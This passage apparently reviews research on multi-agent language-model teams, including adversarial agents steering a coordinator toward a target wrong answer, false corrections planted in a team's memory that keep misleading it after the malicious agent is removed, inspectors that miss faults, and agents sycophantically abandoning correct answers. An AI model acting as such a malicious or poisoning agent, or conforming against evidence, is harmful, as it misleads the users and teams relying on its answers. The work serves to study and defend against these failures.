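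In a separate test, no agent had expert information, and one had the worst possible ranking and was told to sabotage the team. The other agents' rankings got only slightly worse, whatever the team's size. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise diluted the adversary's influence as it had diluted the expert's.

If the agents simply averaged their rankings, an adversary with an extreme ranking should do more harm than an expert does good. Suppose an item belongs in 1st place and three agents put it 3rd. If a fourth agent, an expert, puts it 1st, the average is 2.5, half a place better. If the fourth is an adversary and puts it 15th, the average is 6, three places worse. The small loss observed suggests that the agents mostly disregarded the adversary's ranking instead of averaging it in, perhaps because they knew enough to see that it was absurd. A false but plausible ranking might have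 done more damage.

The experiment doesn't test these explanations against each other. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two old and small models, with only three runs per condition.

### When the score misses the adversary's influence

An adversary can change many of a team's answers without lowering its score much. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied a team in which each specialist holds part of the evidence and a coordinator gives the final answer. The specialists send the coordinator short messages along with the internal numerical state the model builds while reading. All agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model. One malicious specialist supported a particular wrong answer, the target.

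With the malicious specialist on the team, the coordinator chose the target on 5 of 16 sampled questions (31.2%). But the team's accuracy was only 6.2 points, or one question, lower than without the specialist, so the specialist did little harm as judged by this leave-one-out effect.

The two results are consistent because the team was usually wrong even without an attack, answering only 6 of the 16 questions correctly. The attack changed two of those six answers to the target. The coordinator also chose the target on three questions that the team would have gotten wrong without the attack, so the adversary's success on those three did not lower the score.

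Brito and Baquero also calculated Shapley values from how often the team chose the target answer, rather than from its accuracy. The malicious specialist's value was 0.297, nearly equal to the full team's rate of 0.312. To measure steering, an experimenter therefore needs to record which wrong answer the team gives.

Across the full set of 65 questions, the team chose the target 27 times and lost 9 of the 21 answers it had previously got right. It also corrected some earlier mistakes, so accuracy fell by only 9.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.0 points to a gain of 1.5, so the data are compatible with no loss. The adversary may not have caused all 27 choices, because a team that is wrong on two-thirds of the questions will sometimes pick the target without an adversary.

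### A false correction in the team's memory

Some teams save records of tasks they have solved and read the most relevant ones before starting a new task. Ahn and Chang tested whether a false claim is more convincing when it comes from such a record than when an agent states it in the debate. The recorded claim came from a malicious agent, which had included it in its contribution to an earlier task. The team got that task right, so the system saved the claim as part of a successful solution.

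The table shows how often the GPT-5.4-nano team switched to the adversary's chosen wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without an attack.

| Where the honest agents met the false correction | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the debate, from the malicious agent | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| In a record of past success | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| In both | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

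For the middle row, the experimenters replaced the malicious agent with a harmless one before the final question. The team still gave the malicious agent's answer on up to 60% of the questions. A removal test at that stage would therefore underestimate the agent's influence, because its earlier message stays in the team's memory.

One of the medical questions asked which drug to avoid in a patient with heart disease. When the malicious agent stated the false correction directly, an honest agent rejected it and correctly named methylergometrine. When the correction also came from memory, an honest agent acknowledged that methylergometrine was a problem but followed the record and chose oxytocin.

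Ahn and Chang measured this shift in Gemma 4 31B, whose answer probabilities they could read. After seeing the record, and before hearing from the malicious agent, the honest agents gave the false answer an average probability of 0.61. When the honest agents saw the same correction only in the debate, they gave the false answer an average probability of 0.03.

The authors attribute the difference to the credibility of a past success. But timing could explain part of it, because the agents read the record before giving their first answer and heard the direct claim only afterward. Repetition could also contribute, since the false correction could appear in up to three records. A fairer test would show the agents the same text at the same time and equally often, but label it as one colleague's unverified opinion.

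A false record in memory also had a smaller advantage over a direct claim in G-Memory, a system that stores experience more selectively. On TruthfulQA, the record alone misled the team on 13.9% of the questions, compared with 25.3% for the direct claim, partly because the record reached the team in only about half of the cases. On the other two tests, the record alone still did more damage than the direct claim, by about 7 or 8 points.

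## How do the remaining agents change their behaviour?

The remaining agents may take over the missing agent's work or follow a different agent. Their answers may also change for unrelated reasons. A team's score doesn't show which of these happened, so the best evidence comes from experiments that track each agent separately and record how it answers without input from the others.

### Workarounds in Magentic-One

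*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of agents built at Microsoft for general computer tasks. An orchestrator directs four workers: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them. All the agents used GPT-4o except ComputerTerminal, which needs no language model. The removal tests used the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and programming.

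Performance fell by between 21% (without the coding agents) and 39% (without FileSurfer). These must be relative losses, because the intact system solved only about 32% of GAIA's separate test questions and could hardly have lost 39 percentage points. Replacing the orchestrator with a simple one that only chose the next speaker reduced performance by 31%.

According to the logs, some teams found other ways to do the missing agents' work. On a task that seemed to require running code, a team without Coder and ComputerTerminal succeeded by having FileSurfer read the code and work out what it would output. On a task involving a PDF, a team without FileSurfer looked for an online PDF viewer.

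The system's design encourages such workarounds. The orchestrator reads a description of every available team member before making a plan, so it can plan around a missing worker from the start. It also checks whether the team is making progress and writes a new plan if the work stalls.

The remaining agents can sometimes replace a lost tool with a different method, so the measured loss can understate what the removed worker contributes. It is unclear by how much, because Fourney and colleagues mention "several cases" of such workarounds without counting them. Five successful workarounds would add about three percentage points to a score on 165 questions. A useful count would also include failed attempts and similar behaviour in the intact team.

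El Kandoussi counted responses to an absent agent in the group chats described earlier and found 166 across 12 series of runs, after human checkers excluded messages that merely addressed the whole group. None occurred in the series where no agent had crashed, the series where the agents had no group context, or the series where the prompts didn't mention other agents. The rate was about 0.6 per run in the baseline and 2.4 when the agents knew one another by their real model names, although real names may also have made the responses easier to spot. Whether agents react to an absence therefore depends partly on what their prompts tell them about the team.

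### Debates without one agent

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, removed one agent from a debate and reran the whole debate. Each full team had one weak agent (Baichuan2-7B) and two to four strong ones (GPT-3.5). The agents answered alone and then debated for two rounds. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the majority vote before and after the removal.

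| Agents in the intact team | MMLU, strong agent removed | MMLU, weak agent removed | School maths, strong agent removed | School maths, weak agent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 → 56.8 | 66.7 → 64.0 | 76.1 → 75.7 | 76.1 → 81.5 |
| 4 | 67.1 → 62.2 | 67.1 → 68.0 | 81.5 → 77.9 | 81.5 → 83.3 |
| 5 | 65.3 → 64.9 | 65.3 → 66.2 | 84.2 → 79.7 | 84.2 → 80.2 |

The accuracy of each remaining agent helps to separate the effect of losing a vote from a change in the agents' behaviour. Removing a strong agent from the three-agent MMLU debate lowered the other strong agent's accuracy from 65.8% to 60.4% and the weak agent's from 42.3% to 38.7%. The vote's accuracy fell further, by 9.9 points, partly because two agents that disagree cannot form a majority.

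In the three-agent maths debate, removing the weak agent raised the two strong agents' accuracy from 77.5% and 78.8% to 81.5% and 83.8%. Apparently the weak agent had been misleading them with its messages, as well as harming the result with its vote. But removing a weak agent doesn't always help. In the five-agent maths debate, it lowered the vote's accuracy by 4 points.

The vote's accuracy can also stay stable when one agent's accuracy changes greatly. In the five-agent MMLU debate, removing a strong agent lowered the vote's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but the weak agent's accuracy dropped from 64.4% to 33.8%. The weak agent had probably been copying the strong ones. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the weak agent scored almost the same, 33.3%, in the separate four-agent debate, which had the same line-up as the four remaining agents. It is unclear why three strong agents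 helped it so much less than four.

These tests were small, with 200 questions each and five repeats, and the models date from 2023. Comparing teams made up of the same models gives a rough idea of the noise. Removing a strong agent from a team of four leaves the same models as in the intact team of three, yet the two teams' votes on MMLU scored 62.2% and 66.7%. The fall of 9.9 points is well above this 4.5-point difference. The rise of 5.4 points in maths is also probably real, since matching teams there differed by only 1.8 points. Most of the other changes in the table are too small to interpret.

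### Whom the remaining agents follow

Removing one agent can increase the influence of another. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, describe this kind of influence with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to study how opinions change in groups. Let s(i) be the probability that agent i first gives to an answer, and b(i, t) the probability it gives in round t. Then

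b(i, t+1) = γ s(i) + (1 − γ) [ α b(i, t) + (1 − α) Σ w(i, j) b(j, t) ]

Here γ is agent i's attachment to its first opinion, α is the weight of its latest opinion relative to other agents' opinions, and w(i, j) is the share of its attention that goes to agent j. These shares add up to 1.

Suppose agent A has γ = 0.5 and α = 0, and gives three-quarters of its attention to B and a quarter to C. At first, A gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, B gives it 0.9 and C gives it 0.2. After one round, A's probability is

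0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.76

If the experimenter removes B and A's other settings stay the same, C gets all of A's attention:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A now depends on C four times as much as before. This re-coupling happens without any change to A's model or prompt.

Real agents are harder to predict because the weights vary from question to question, as Bause and colleagues found in tests with GPT-5.4 Mini. An agent's influence depended mainly on its confidence relative to the others, but also on how much they agreed with it at the start. Removing the most confident agent may make a less confident one the most influential, so weights estimated from the full team may not apply to the smaller team.

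### Imagining that a colleague is absent

Running a debate again takes a lot of computation, so Cui and colleagues proposed a shortcut. After the normal debate, they asked each remaining agent to rethink the question while "disregarding the response" of a named agent. If one agent is removed from a five-agent, three-round debate, a re-run requires each of the other four to read six answers and write three. The shortcut requires only one new answer from each.

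An agent asked to ignore a colleague, B, can still see B's messages, which have already influenced what the other agents wrote. Even if it tries to ignore B, it may follow another agent, C, who is repeating B's argument. The request also gives the agent another chance to change its answer, which it might do for reasons unrelated to B.

The shortcut sometimes gave nearly the same score as a real removal. For the weak agent in the three-agent maths debate, the shortcut gave 81.1% and the re-run gave 81.5%. For a strong agent in the same debate, the shortcut gave 81.1%, a rise of 5 points, but the re-run gave 75.7%, a slight fall.

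Cui and colleagues argue that the two methods agree because the differences between them lie within the "limits of agreement" on a Bland–Altman plot, a standard chart for comparing two measurements. These limits are 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average difference, so about 95% of the points will normally lie inside them even if the methods disagree badly. The evidence for agreement therefore depends on whether the limits are narrow.

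Lu and colleagues tested a related shortcut with newer models. They had an outside judge model, rather than the agents themselves, predict whether a reduced team would succeed, then compared the predictions with real runs of every possible smaller team. On PlanCraft, 30% to 52% of the predictions were wrong, mostly because the judge predicted success for teams that failed. Always predicting failure would have been more accurate for the centralised and hybrid teams, which succeeded on average only 11% to 15% of the time across all combinations of agents.

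Stronger judges did not make more accurate predictions. R², one measure of accuracy, is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. For independent PlanCraft teams, R² was 0.38 with GPT-5 mini as the judge and −17.90 with GPT-5.4. Lu and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5 mini a detailed rubric, having it revise its prediction, and taking a majority vote over three predictions, but none of these helped consistently.

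The judges were sometimes better at ranking the reduced teams than at predicting their scores. For centralised PlanCraft teams, their rankings correlated with the real rankings at 0.67 to 0.80, not far below the agreement between two sets of real runs. For hybrid teams, the correlation was close to zero.

On LiveCodeBench, the judges seem to have overestimated how well the other agents could compensate for losing the Coder. When the agents worked independently, the judges predicted a success rate of 0% to 10% for teams without the Coder, close to the true value of zero. They predicted much higher rates when the agents could communicate, although no other agent had the tool for writing a program.

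These results are strong evidence against replacing real removals with a judge's predictions, but weaker evidence against Cui and colleagues' shortcut, in which the debaters themselves answer again.

### Why does an agent change its answer?

An agent in a debate may change its answer for at least three reasons, and each requires a different control.

| Reason | What causes the change | Control |
|---|---|---|
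| Random change | The model answers differently when asked again | Ask again in the same words, without the colleagues' messages |
| Conformity | Other agents give a different answer | Show the colleagues' answers without their reasons |
| Persuasion | The reasons are convincing | Show the same answer with and without relevant reasons |

Wynn and colleagues studied debates that mixed GPT-4o mini with two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after the debate. On MMLU, debate lowered the accuracy of a team with one GPT-4o mini agent and two Mistral agents from 65.8% to 58.8%.

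The weaker agents may not have caused the drop, because three Mistral agents debating among themselves lost even more accuracy, falling from 33.6% to 24.4%. A team with one agent of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%. With two GPT-4o mini agents and one Mistral agent, accuracy fell by 2 points, which is less than the standard error of either score. These results don't show that weaker models usually harm a debate, although they can.

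Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This suggests social pressure, but question difficulty could also explain it, because hard questions produce more disagreement and a model is also more likely to change its answer to them by chance. Wynn and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they had no condition in which agents answered again without seeing the others' answers. An increase in agreement with an adversary is ambiguous in the same way.

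### How many changes happen anyway?

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control, in which agents answer again without seeing the others' answers. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Starting from the same first answer, each agent answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons.

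| What the agent did | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 |
| Kept its answer when alone, but adopted a colleague's after seeing only the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 |
| Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but adopted a colleague's after seeing the reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 |

In the remaining cases, the agent either kept its answer throughout or changed in some other way. The wrong-to-wrong changes are not shown.

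The agents changed 37% of their answers without seeing any colleague's message. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same in this control condition, 29.3% switched to a colleague's answer when the agent saw the others' answers. Without the control, the colleagues would seem much more influential. Agents that saw only the others' answers changed their own in 46.9% of cases, but in more than half of those cases the agent also changed its answer when alone.

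Even the 29.3% may include some random changes, because each agent answered only once in each condition. An agent that kept its answer when alone might have changed it on a second attempt, possibly to a colleague's answer by chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, repeated answers to the same prompt differed in 22.4% of comparisons. Asking each agent several times without colleagues would give a better estimate.

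The wording of the control prompt also affects how many answers change. On GPQA-Diamond, 8.8% of answers changed when the prompt was only a request to answer again, compared with 16.7% when it was an instruction to reconsider. The rate also varies widely by model, so each model needs its own baseline. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing another agent's message, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

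Debate improved the group's accuracy no more than having the agents reconsider alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the first vote was right 76.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.35% whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's reasons, but the latter used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasons corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong. The debate was a single round between copies of one model, so a mixed team might benefit more.

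### Persuasion or repetition?

To test persuasion more directly, Hao and colleagues showed agents a wrong answer from one other agent, presented in four forms. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. These rates are higher than in an ordinary debate because the researchers used 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead.

| What accompanied the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
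|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that didn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasons | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted a colleague's wrong answer more often when it came with plausible reasons than when it came with irrelevant text. The difference was 25 points for DeepSeek and 18 for Qwen, so the content of the colleague's argument seems to matter. Length may explain some of the difference, because the plausible reasons were about 100 tokens longer. Irrelevant text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer but DeepSeek less likely.

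Showing a model an answer without reasons doesn't fully isolate conformity either, because the model might respond to the repeated text regardless of who wrote it. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, using six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After a model answered, they inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

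| What the models saw before answering again | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to check the answer | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, each from a numbered person | 57.4% |
| The same, each from a member of an expert panel | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity remained when the text had no named speaker. Labelling each line as coming from a person reduced conformity, while the expert panel increased it by 13 points. For these small models, repetition of the answer was the main cause. To measure social influence, an experimenter therefore needs to compare the effect of a colleague's message with that of the same text without a speaker.

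Another control keeps the speakers but makes them disagree with each other. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared participants who all gave the same wrong answer with participants who gave different answers. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply when the other participants were unanimous, but adding more participants had little effect when they disagreed. This shows that unanimity lowered accuracy, rather than the conversation format, though unanimity also means that one answer is repeated more often.

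### Sycophancy between agents

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree too readily, and most research on it concerns agreement with users. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to debates in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its task. GPT-5 mini read the debates and scored each agent from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for pure echoing. Across debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B agents on common-sense questions, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers.

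The correlation is less informative than it looks because the two measures overlap. GPT-5 mini's scoring instructions were to look for agents that had changed their responses to match others, which includes any agent that switches from a right answer to another agent's wrong one. A fairer test would score the agent's reasoning without revealing whether its answer had changed.

Yao and colleagues also varied sycophancy directly, using eight role prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", who disagrees readily, to a "peacemaker", who seeks agreement. They tried every pairing. Two Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers. In debates between Qwen and Llama on common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest when both were troublemakers. Prompts that encourage agreement can therefore worsen a debate's results, but the best and worst of 81 combinations would differ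 somewhat by chance alone. The experiment also doesn't show what share of answer changes in ordinary debates is due to sycophancy.

Simple instructions have not reliably worked. Wynn and colleagues told agents they would receive a payoff only for a correct answer, but this didn't significantly reduce harmful changes and often increased them. Hao and colleagues prompted the agents most likely to adopt another agent's answer to be more independent. Those agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

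### Do newer models still give way?

Newer models still change their answers under pressure, but in different conditions from older models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model it tested. Conformity was strong when the other participants' answer was close to the model's own and negligible when the two were far apart. Ten participants were often no more influential than five. This suggests that a remaining agent is more likely to accept another agent's small error than a large one.

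More capable models don't always conform less. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested models in simulated social situations, such as those at work or in education, and measured conformity of 64% for GPT-4o mini, the least capable model in the test, 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. These situations differ from debates over questions with a right answer, so the percentages may not apply to such debates.

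Giving way can also improve a model's answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested how models respond to one line of disagreement. When the line stated a fairly confident opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When the line expressed only doubt, the model abandoned wrong answers more often, by 17.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash abandoned wrong answers more often even when the opinion was fairly confident. The same message from a faulty or adversarial agent could therefore mislead one remaining agent and prompt another to correct a mistake.

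## What decides whether the remaining agents can recover?

The remaining agents recover best when they can get the information they need without the missing or faulty agent. They also need the skill to use that information, and they must not follow the faulty agent's message anyway. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They made the first agent in a pipeline err, then varied how many later agents could see the original problem. This changes the later agents' re-derivability, which is how much of the needed information an agent can rebuild from the original problem without the upstream message.

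### One mistake, four levels of access

In the pipeline, four agents solve mathematical word problems. The first extracts the facts, the second sets up the calculation, the third computes the result and the fourth formats the answer. In the strict version, each later agent sees only the previous agent's message, so it cannot look up anything the first agent left out or got wrong.

The experimenters put a false intermediate step and a wrong answer into every message from the first agent. They showed the original problem to none, one, two or three of the later agents, starting with the second agent. Every condition used the same 120 problems from GSM-Hard, a harder version of a school maths test, with the temperature set to zero.

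Bu and colleagues measure recovery by retention, the share of its normal accuracy that a pipeline keeps when the fault is present. If k is the number of later agents that see the problem, then

retention(k) = accuracy with the fault(k) / accuracy without the fault(k)

These are the results for Qwen3-14B, their main model:

| Later agents that see the problem | Accuracy with the fault | Accuracy without the fault | Retention |
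|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% | 56.7% | 0.368 |
| 1 | 53.3% | 70.0% | 0.762 |
| 2 | 60.0% | 86.7% | 0.692 |
| 3 | 60.0% | 86.7% | 0.692 |

The denominator has to change with k because letting agents see the problem also helps when there is no fault. Dividing by the strict pipeline's 56.7% throughout would give a retention of 60.0 / 56.7 = 1.06 with three informed agents, as if the fault had improved the result. Dividing by 86.7%, the fault-free score with three informed agents, compares two pipelines that differ only in the fault.

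Accuracy with the fault rose on all four models:

| Model | With the fault, k = 0 → 3 | Gain in points | Without the fault, k = 0 → 3 | Retention, k = 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% → 60.0% | 39.2 | 56.7% → 86.7% | 0.368 → 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% → 57.5% | 37.5 | 69.2% → 80.8% | 0.289 → 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 19.2% → 58.3% | 39.2 | 83.3% → 82.5% | 0.230 → 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% → 36.7% | 23.3 | 20.0% → 38.3% | 0.667 → 0.957 |

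Llama's strict pipeline solved only 24 of the 120 problems even without the fault, so there were few correct answers to lose, and the fault's effect was too small to detect. Its high retention therefore doesn't mean that it resists errors well, and only the results from the other three models provide evidence about recovery from the fault.

On those three models, letting one agent see the problem again accounted for 83% to 96% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 54% on Llama. For Qwen3-14B, this first step added only about 60 tokens per problem to a total of 918. When a second Qwen3-14B agent saw the problem, the faulty pipeline solved eight more problems, but retention fell because the pipeline without the fault improved by even more. Bu and colleagues say that showing the problem to further agents "buys nothing", which is true of retention but not quite of accuracy.

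### Information or just a longer prompt?

An agent that sees the problem again also gets a longer prompt, and the extra text might help regardless of its content. To test this, Bu and colleagues showed all three later agents the problem with some or all of its words replaced by blanks, keeping the number of word slots the same.

With every word of the problem blanked out, the faulty Qwen3-14B pipeline solved 19.2% of the problems, about the same as when the agents saw no problem at all (20.8%). Accuracy rose to 23.3% with a quarter of the words visible, 37.5% with half, 48.3% with three-quarters and 60.0% with all of them. The other models also did much better with the full text than with blanks. On Phi-4, accuracy was 18.3% with the blanked prompts and 58.3% with the full ones, even though the blanked prompts were slightly longer (908 tokens compared with 880). Prompt length therefore can't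 explain the difference, which leaves the content of the problem.

It is less clear how much a partial view helps. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests similar pipelines without any fault. On three models, showing half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the accuracy lost in the strict pipeline, and showing three-quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. The value of a partial view probably depends on which words are missing, because a word problem may be unsolvable without one particular number or relationship.

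### Recovery as solving the problem again

Even without the fault, the strict pipeline scored lower than a single call to the same model on three of the four models: 56.7% against 83.3% on Qwen3-14B, 69.2% against 81.7% on Qwen3-8B, and 20.0% against 51.7% on Llama. On Phi-4 the pipeline scored 83.3% and the single call 77.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A shorter pipeline, with agents that understand, solve and answer, scored about the same as the single call on every model.

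A later agent that sees the problem can ignore its place in the pipeline and solve the whole problem, much as a single call would. Part of the apparent recovery therefore comes from undoing harm that the strict design causes even without a fault. On Qwen3-14B, showing the problem to all three later agents added 39.2 points with the fault and 30.0 without it. The difference of 9.2 points is the gain specific to the fault, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero (−2.5 to 20.8). On Phi-4, the problem text didn't help the pipeline without the fault, so the whole gain was specific to the fault. The shorter pipeline showed a clear fault-specific gain on all four models.

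Bu and colleagues' fault-free study of 21 open-weight models measured the harm done by the strict design, in which later agents see only the previous message. The largest loss was 40.5 points, for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It solved 15.0% under the strict design and 55.5% when the later agents also saw the problem. The newer Gemma 4 12B still lost 37.0 points.

Much of this loss depended on what one agent passed on. In one pipeline, an agent was told to list the problem's numerical quantities and its question. Also telling it to keep "every relationship stated between them" reduced Gemma 3 12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. A good message can partly replace access to the problem because the next agent can rebuild what it needs from the message.

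The fault-free study also helps explain why the first informed agent mattered so much in the experiment with a fault. That agent always came directly after the fault, so its position could have been the reason. In a pipeline where one handoff lost information, showing the original problem to the receiving agent worked better than showing it to the sending agent on all seven models tested. On MATH-500, showing it to the sending agent was slightly worse than doing nothing.

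### When agents see the problem but follow the error

Agents that can see the problem may still fail to recover. When all three later agents could see it, the faulty Phi-4 pipeline solved 58.3% of the problems, compared with 82.5% without the fault. When Bu and colleagues replaced the first agent's faulty message with a fixed line that contained no useful information, accuracy rose to 79.2%. The later agents had been able to solve most of these problems, but the wrong message had misled them.

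The same replacement, however, made no detectable difference on the two Qwen models. A longer filler text, matched to the length of the faulty message, lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 60.0% to 40.8%, so the harm from an empty message depends on its form as well as on the model.

Recovery varied widely across six other kinds of reasoning task. When the later agents saw the problem, Phi-4's retention rose from 0.300 to 0.925 on logical deduction but only from 0.033 to 0.058 on grid navigation, although the pipeline solved all 120 grid problems without the fault. Qwen3-14B reached only 0.225 on grid navigation. The agents usually gave wrong answers to problems they could see and were able to solve, which counts against the claim in the paper's title that re-derivability "decides" what a pipeline recovers.

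### Inspectors that can and cannot see the problem

Huang and colleagues added an inspector to a team, and it repaired most of the damage from a faulty agent, but it could see the task in the chat history. Bu and colleagues compared a "grounded" inspector, which sees the original problem, with a "blind" one, which doesn't. The table gives accuracy with the fault present.

| Model | No inspector | Blind inspector | Grounded inspector |
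|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 20.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-4 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 5.8% | 41.7% |

On the Qwen models, the blind inspector did not change whether any of the 120 problems was solved correctly. It could check that the working was consistent but had nothing to compare the numbers with. When there was no fault to find, adding a blind inspector lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 82.5% to 63.3% and Llama's from 20.0% to 6.7%.

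The grounded inspector may explain only part of the higher scores. The paper's label for the matching fault-free pipeline suggests that the three ordinary later agents also saw the problem. If they did, the fairer comparison is with the earlier faulty pipelines in which those three agents saw the problem and there was no inspector. By that comparison, the grounded inspector adds 20 to 22 points on the first three models and 5 on Llama. The gain is still large on three models, but much smaller than the 57 to 61 points in the table.

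*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a study of financial reports, found that false numbers were harder to detect in the final report than in the notes where they first appeared. It used a chain of four agents, consisting of a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer without access to the source documents. Singh and Pawar changed 346 numbers in the researcher's notes. In one example, the notes gave Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculated a rise of 8.3% from the false figure, the writer blamed the rise on supply problems, and the reviewer approved the report as well reasoned. GPT-4o, reading each agent's output without the sources, flagged 72.0% of the false numbers in the researcher's notes but only 50.9% in the final report.

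Singh and Pawar then added a program that checked numbers against reference figures. 16.2% of the false numbers survived when the program ran after every handoff, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end and 60.7% with no check. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it found, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of having a chance to make repairs. When an early check caught a false number, the next agent dropped the number without putting in the right one in about a third of cases.

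### Why the full history also carries the fault

Bu and colleagues tested whether giving each agent the outputs of all earlier agents, but not the original problem, would make up for missing information. Without the fault, this raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 56.7% to 78.3%. With the fault, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 21.7%, and the other three models did slightly worse than they had without the additional outputs.

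The fault was in the first message, so everything in the history either contained the error or followed from it. Showing the later agents more of the history therefore gave them no independent source to check the error against. When the agents also saw the original problem, the faulty Qwen3-14B pipeline again reached 60.0%.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments with damaged messages support this explanation in tasks outside mathematics. Forwarding another copy of the corrupt evidence did not remove the error, and fetching the evidence again helped only if the new copy was clean. When the new copy was also corrupt, a team with a separate direct route for the evidence still succeeded in all 18 runs, but it failed every time the fault affected that route too.

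Many real systems give their agents more information than the strict pipeline does. AutoGen and ChatDev, two frameworks for building agent teams, normally pass on the task as well as earlier messages. The strict pipeline shows clearly what happens when information is missing, but its losses are probably larger than a typical team's.

### How far the results apply

Bu and colleagues tested small open-weight models with step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. The main results cover one type of fault, in one position, on the first 120 GSM-Hard problems. Models might detect wrong messages more often if they reasoned at length, and less often on tasks without a checkable answer.

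The authors treat only two comparisons as confirmatory: showing the problem to all or none of the three later agents, and blanking out all or none of its words. They call the rest exploratory, including the results for inspectors, full history, the single call and the first informed agent. Even for the two confirmatory comparisons, they fixed the analysis plan after seeing the accuracy curves. Still, the effects are much too large to be run-to-run noise. Repeating Qwen3-14B's runs changed at most 4 of the 120 results in any condition, while showing the problem to all three later agents raised the number of problems solved by 28 to 47.

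A stronger model can't make up for a complete lack of information. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) showed this with the memory of a single agent, where the idea of re-derivability first appeared. Suppose someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $46. A false note says the pens cost $27 altogether, so the model arrives at $55. A later session receives a short summary of the first, and the user points out that the pens subtotal was wrong.

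When the summary kept only the conclusion, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Grok 4.3 ever recovered the right total, which can't be calculated without the prices. When the summary kept the prices and quantities, both recovered it at least 99% of the time. Padding the conclusion-only summary with extra text didn't help. Both models declined to answer when the summary was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, Grok gave a wrong answer 57% of the time and Llama 17%.

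When the summary kept only part of the information, the stronger model's success rate was 46 points higher than the weaker one's. There was no gap when the summary kept everything or nothing. In a team, a more capable agent may therefore compensate better for another agent's failure, but only if some of the information survives.

### What this means for removing one agent

These results suggest that how much performance appears to drop when an agent is removed depends on what information and skills the other agents share. This is an inference, because none of these experiments removed the same agent from otherwise identical teams while varying what the others could see and do.

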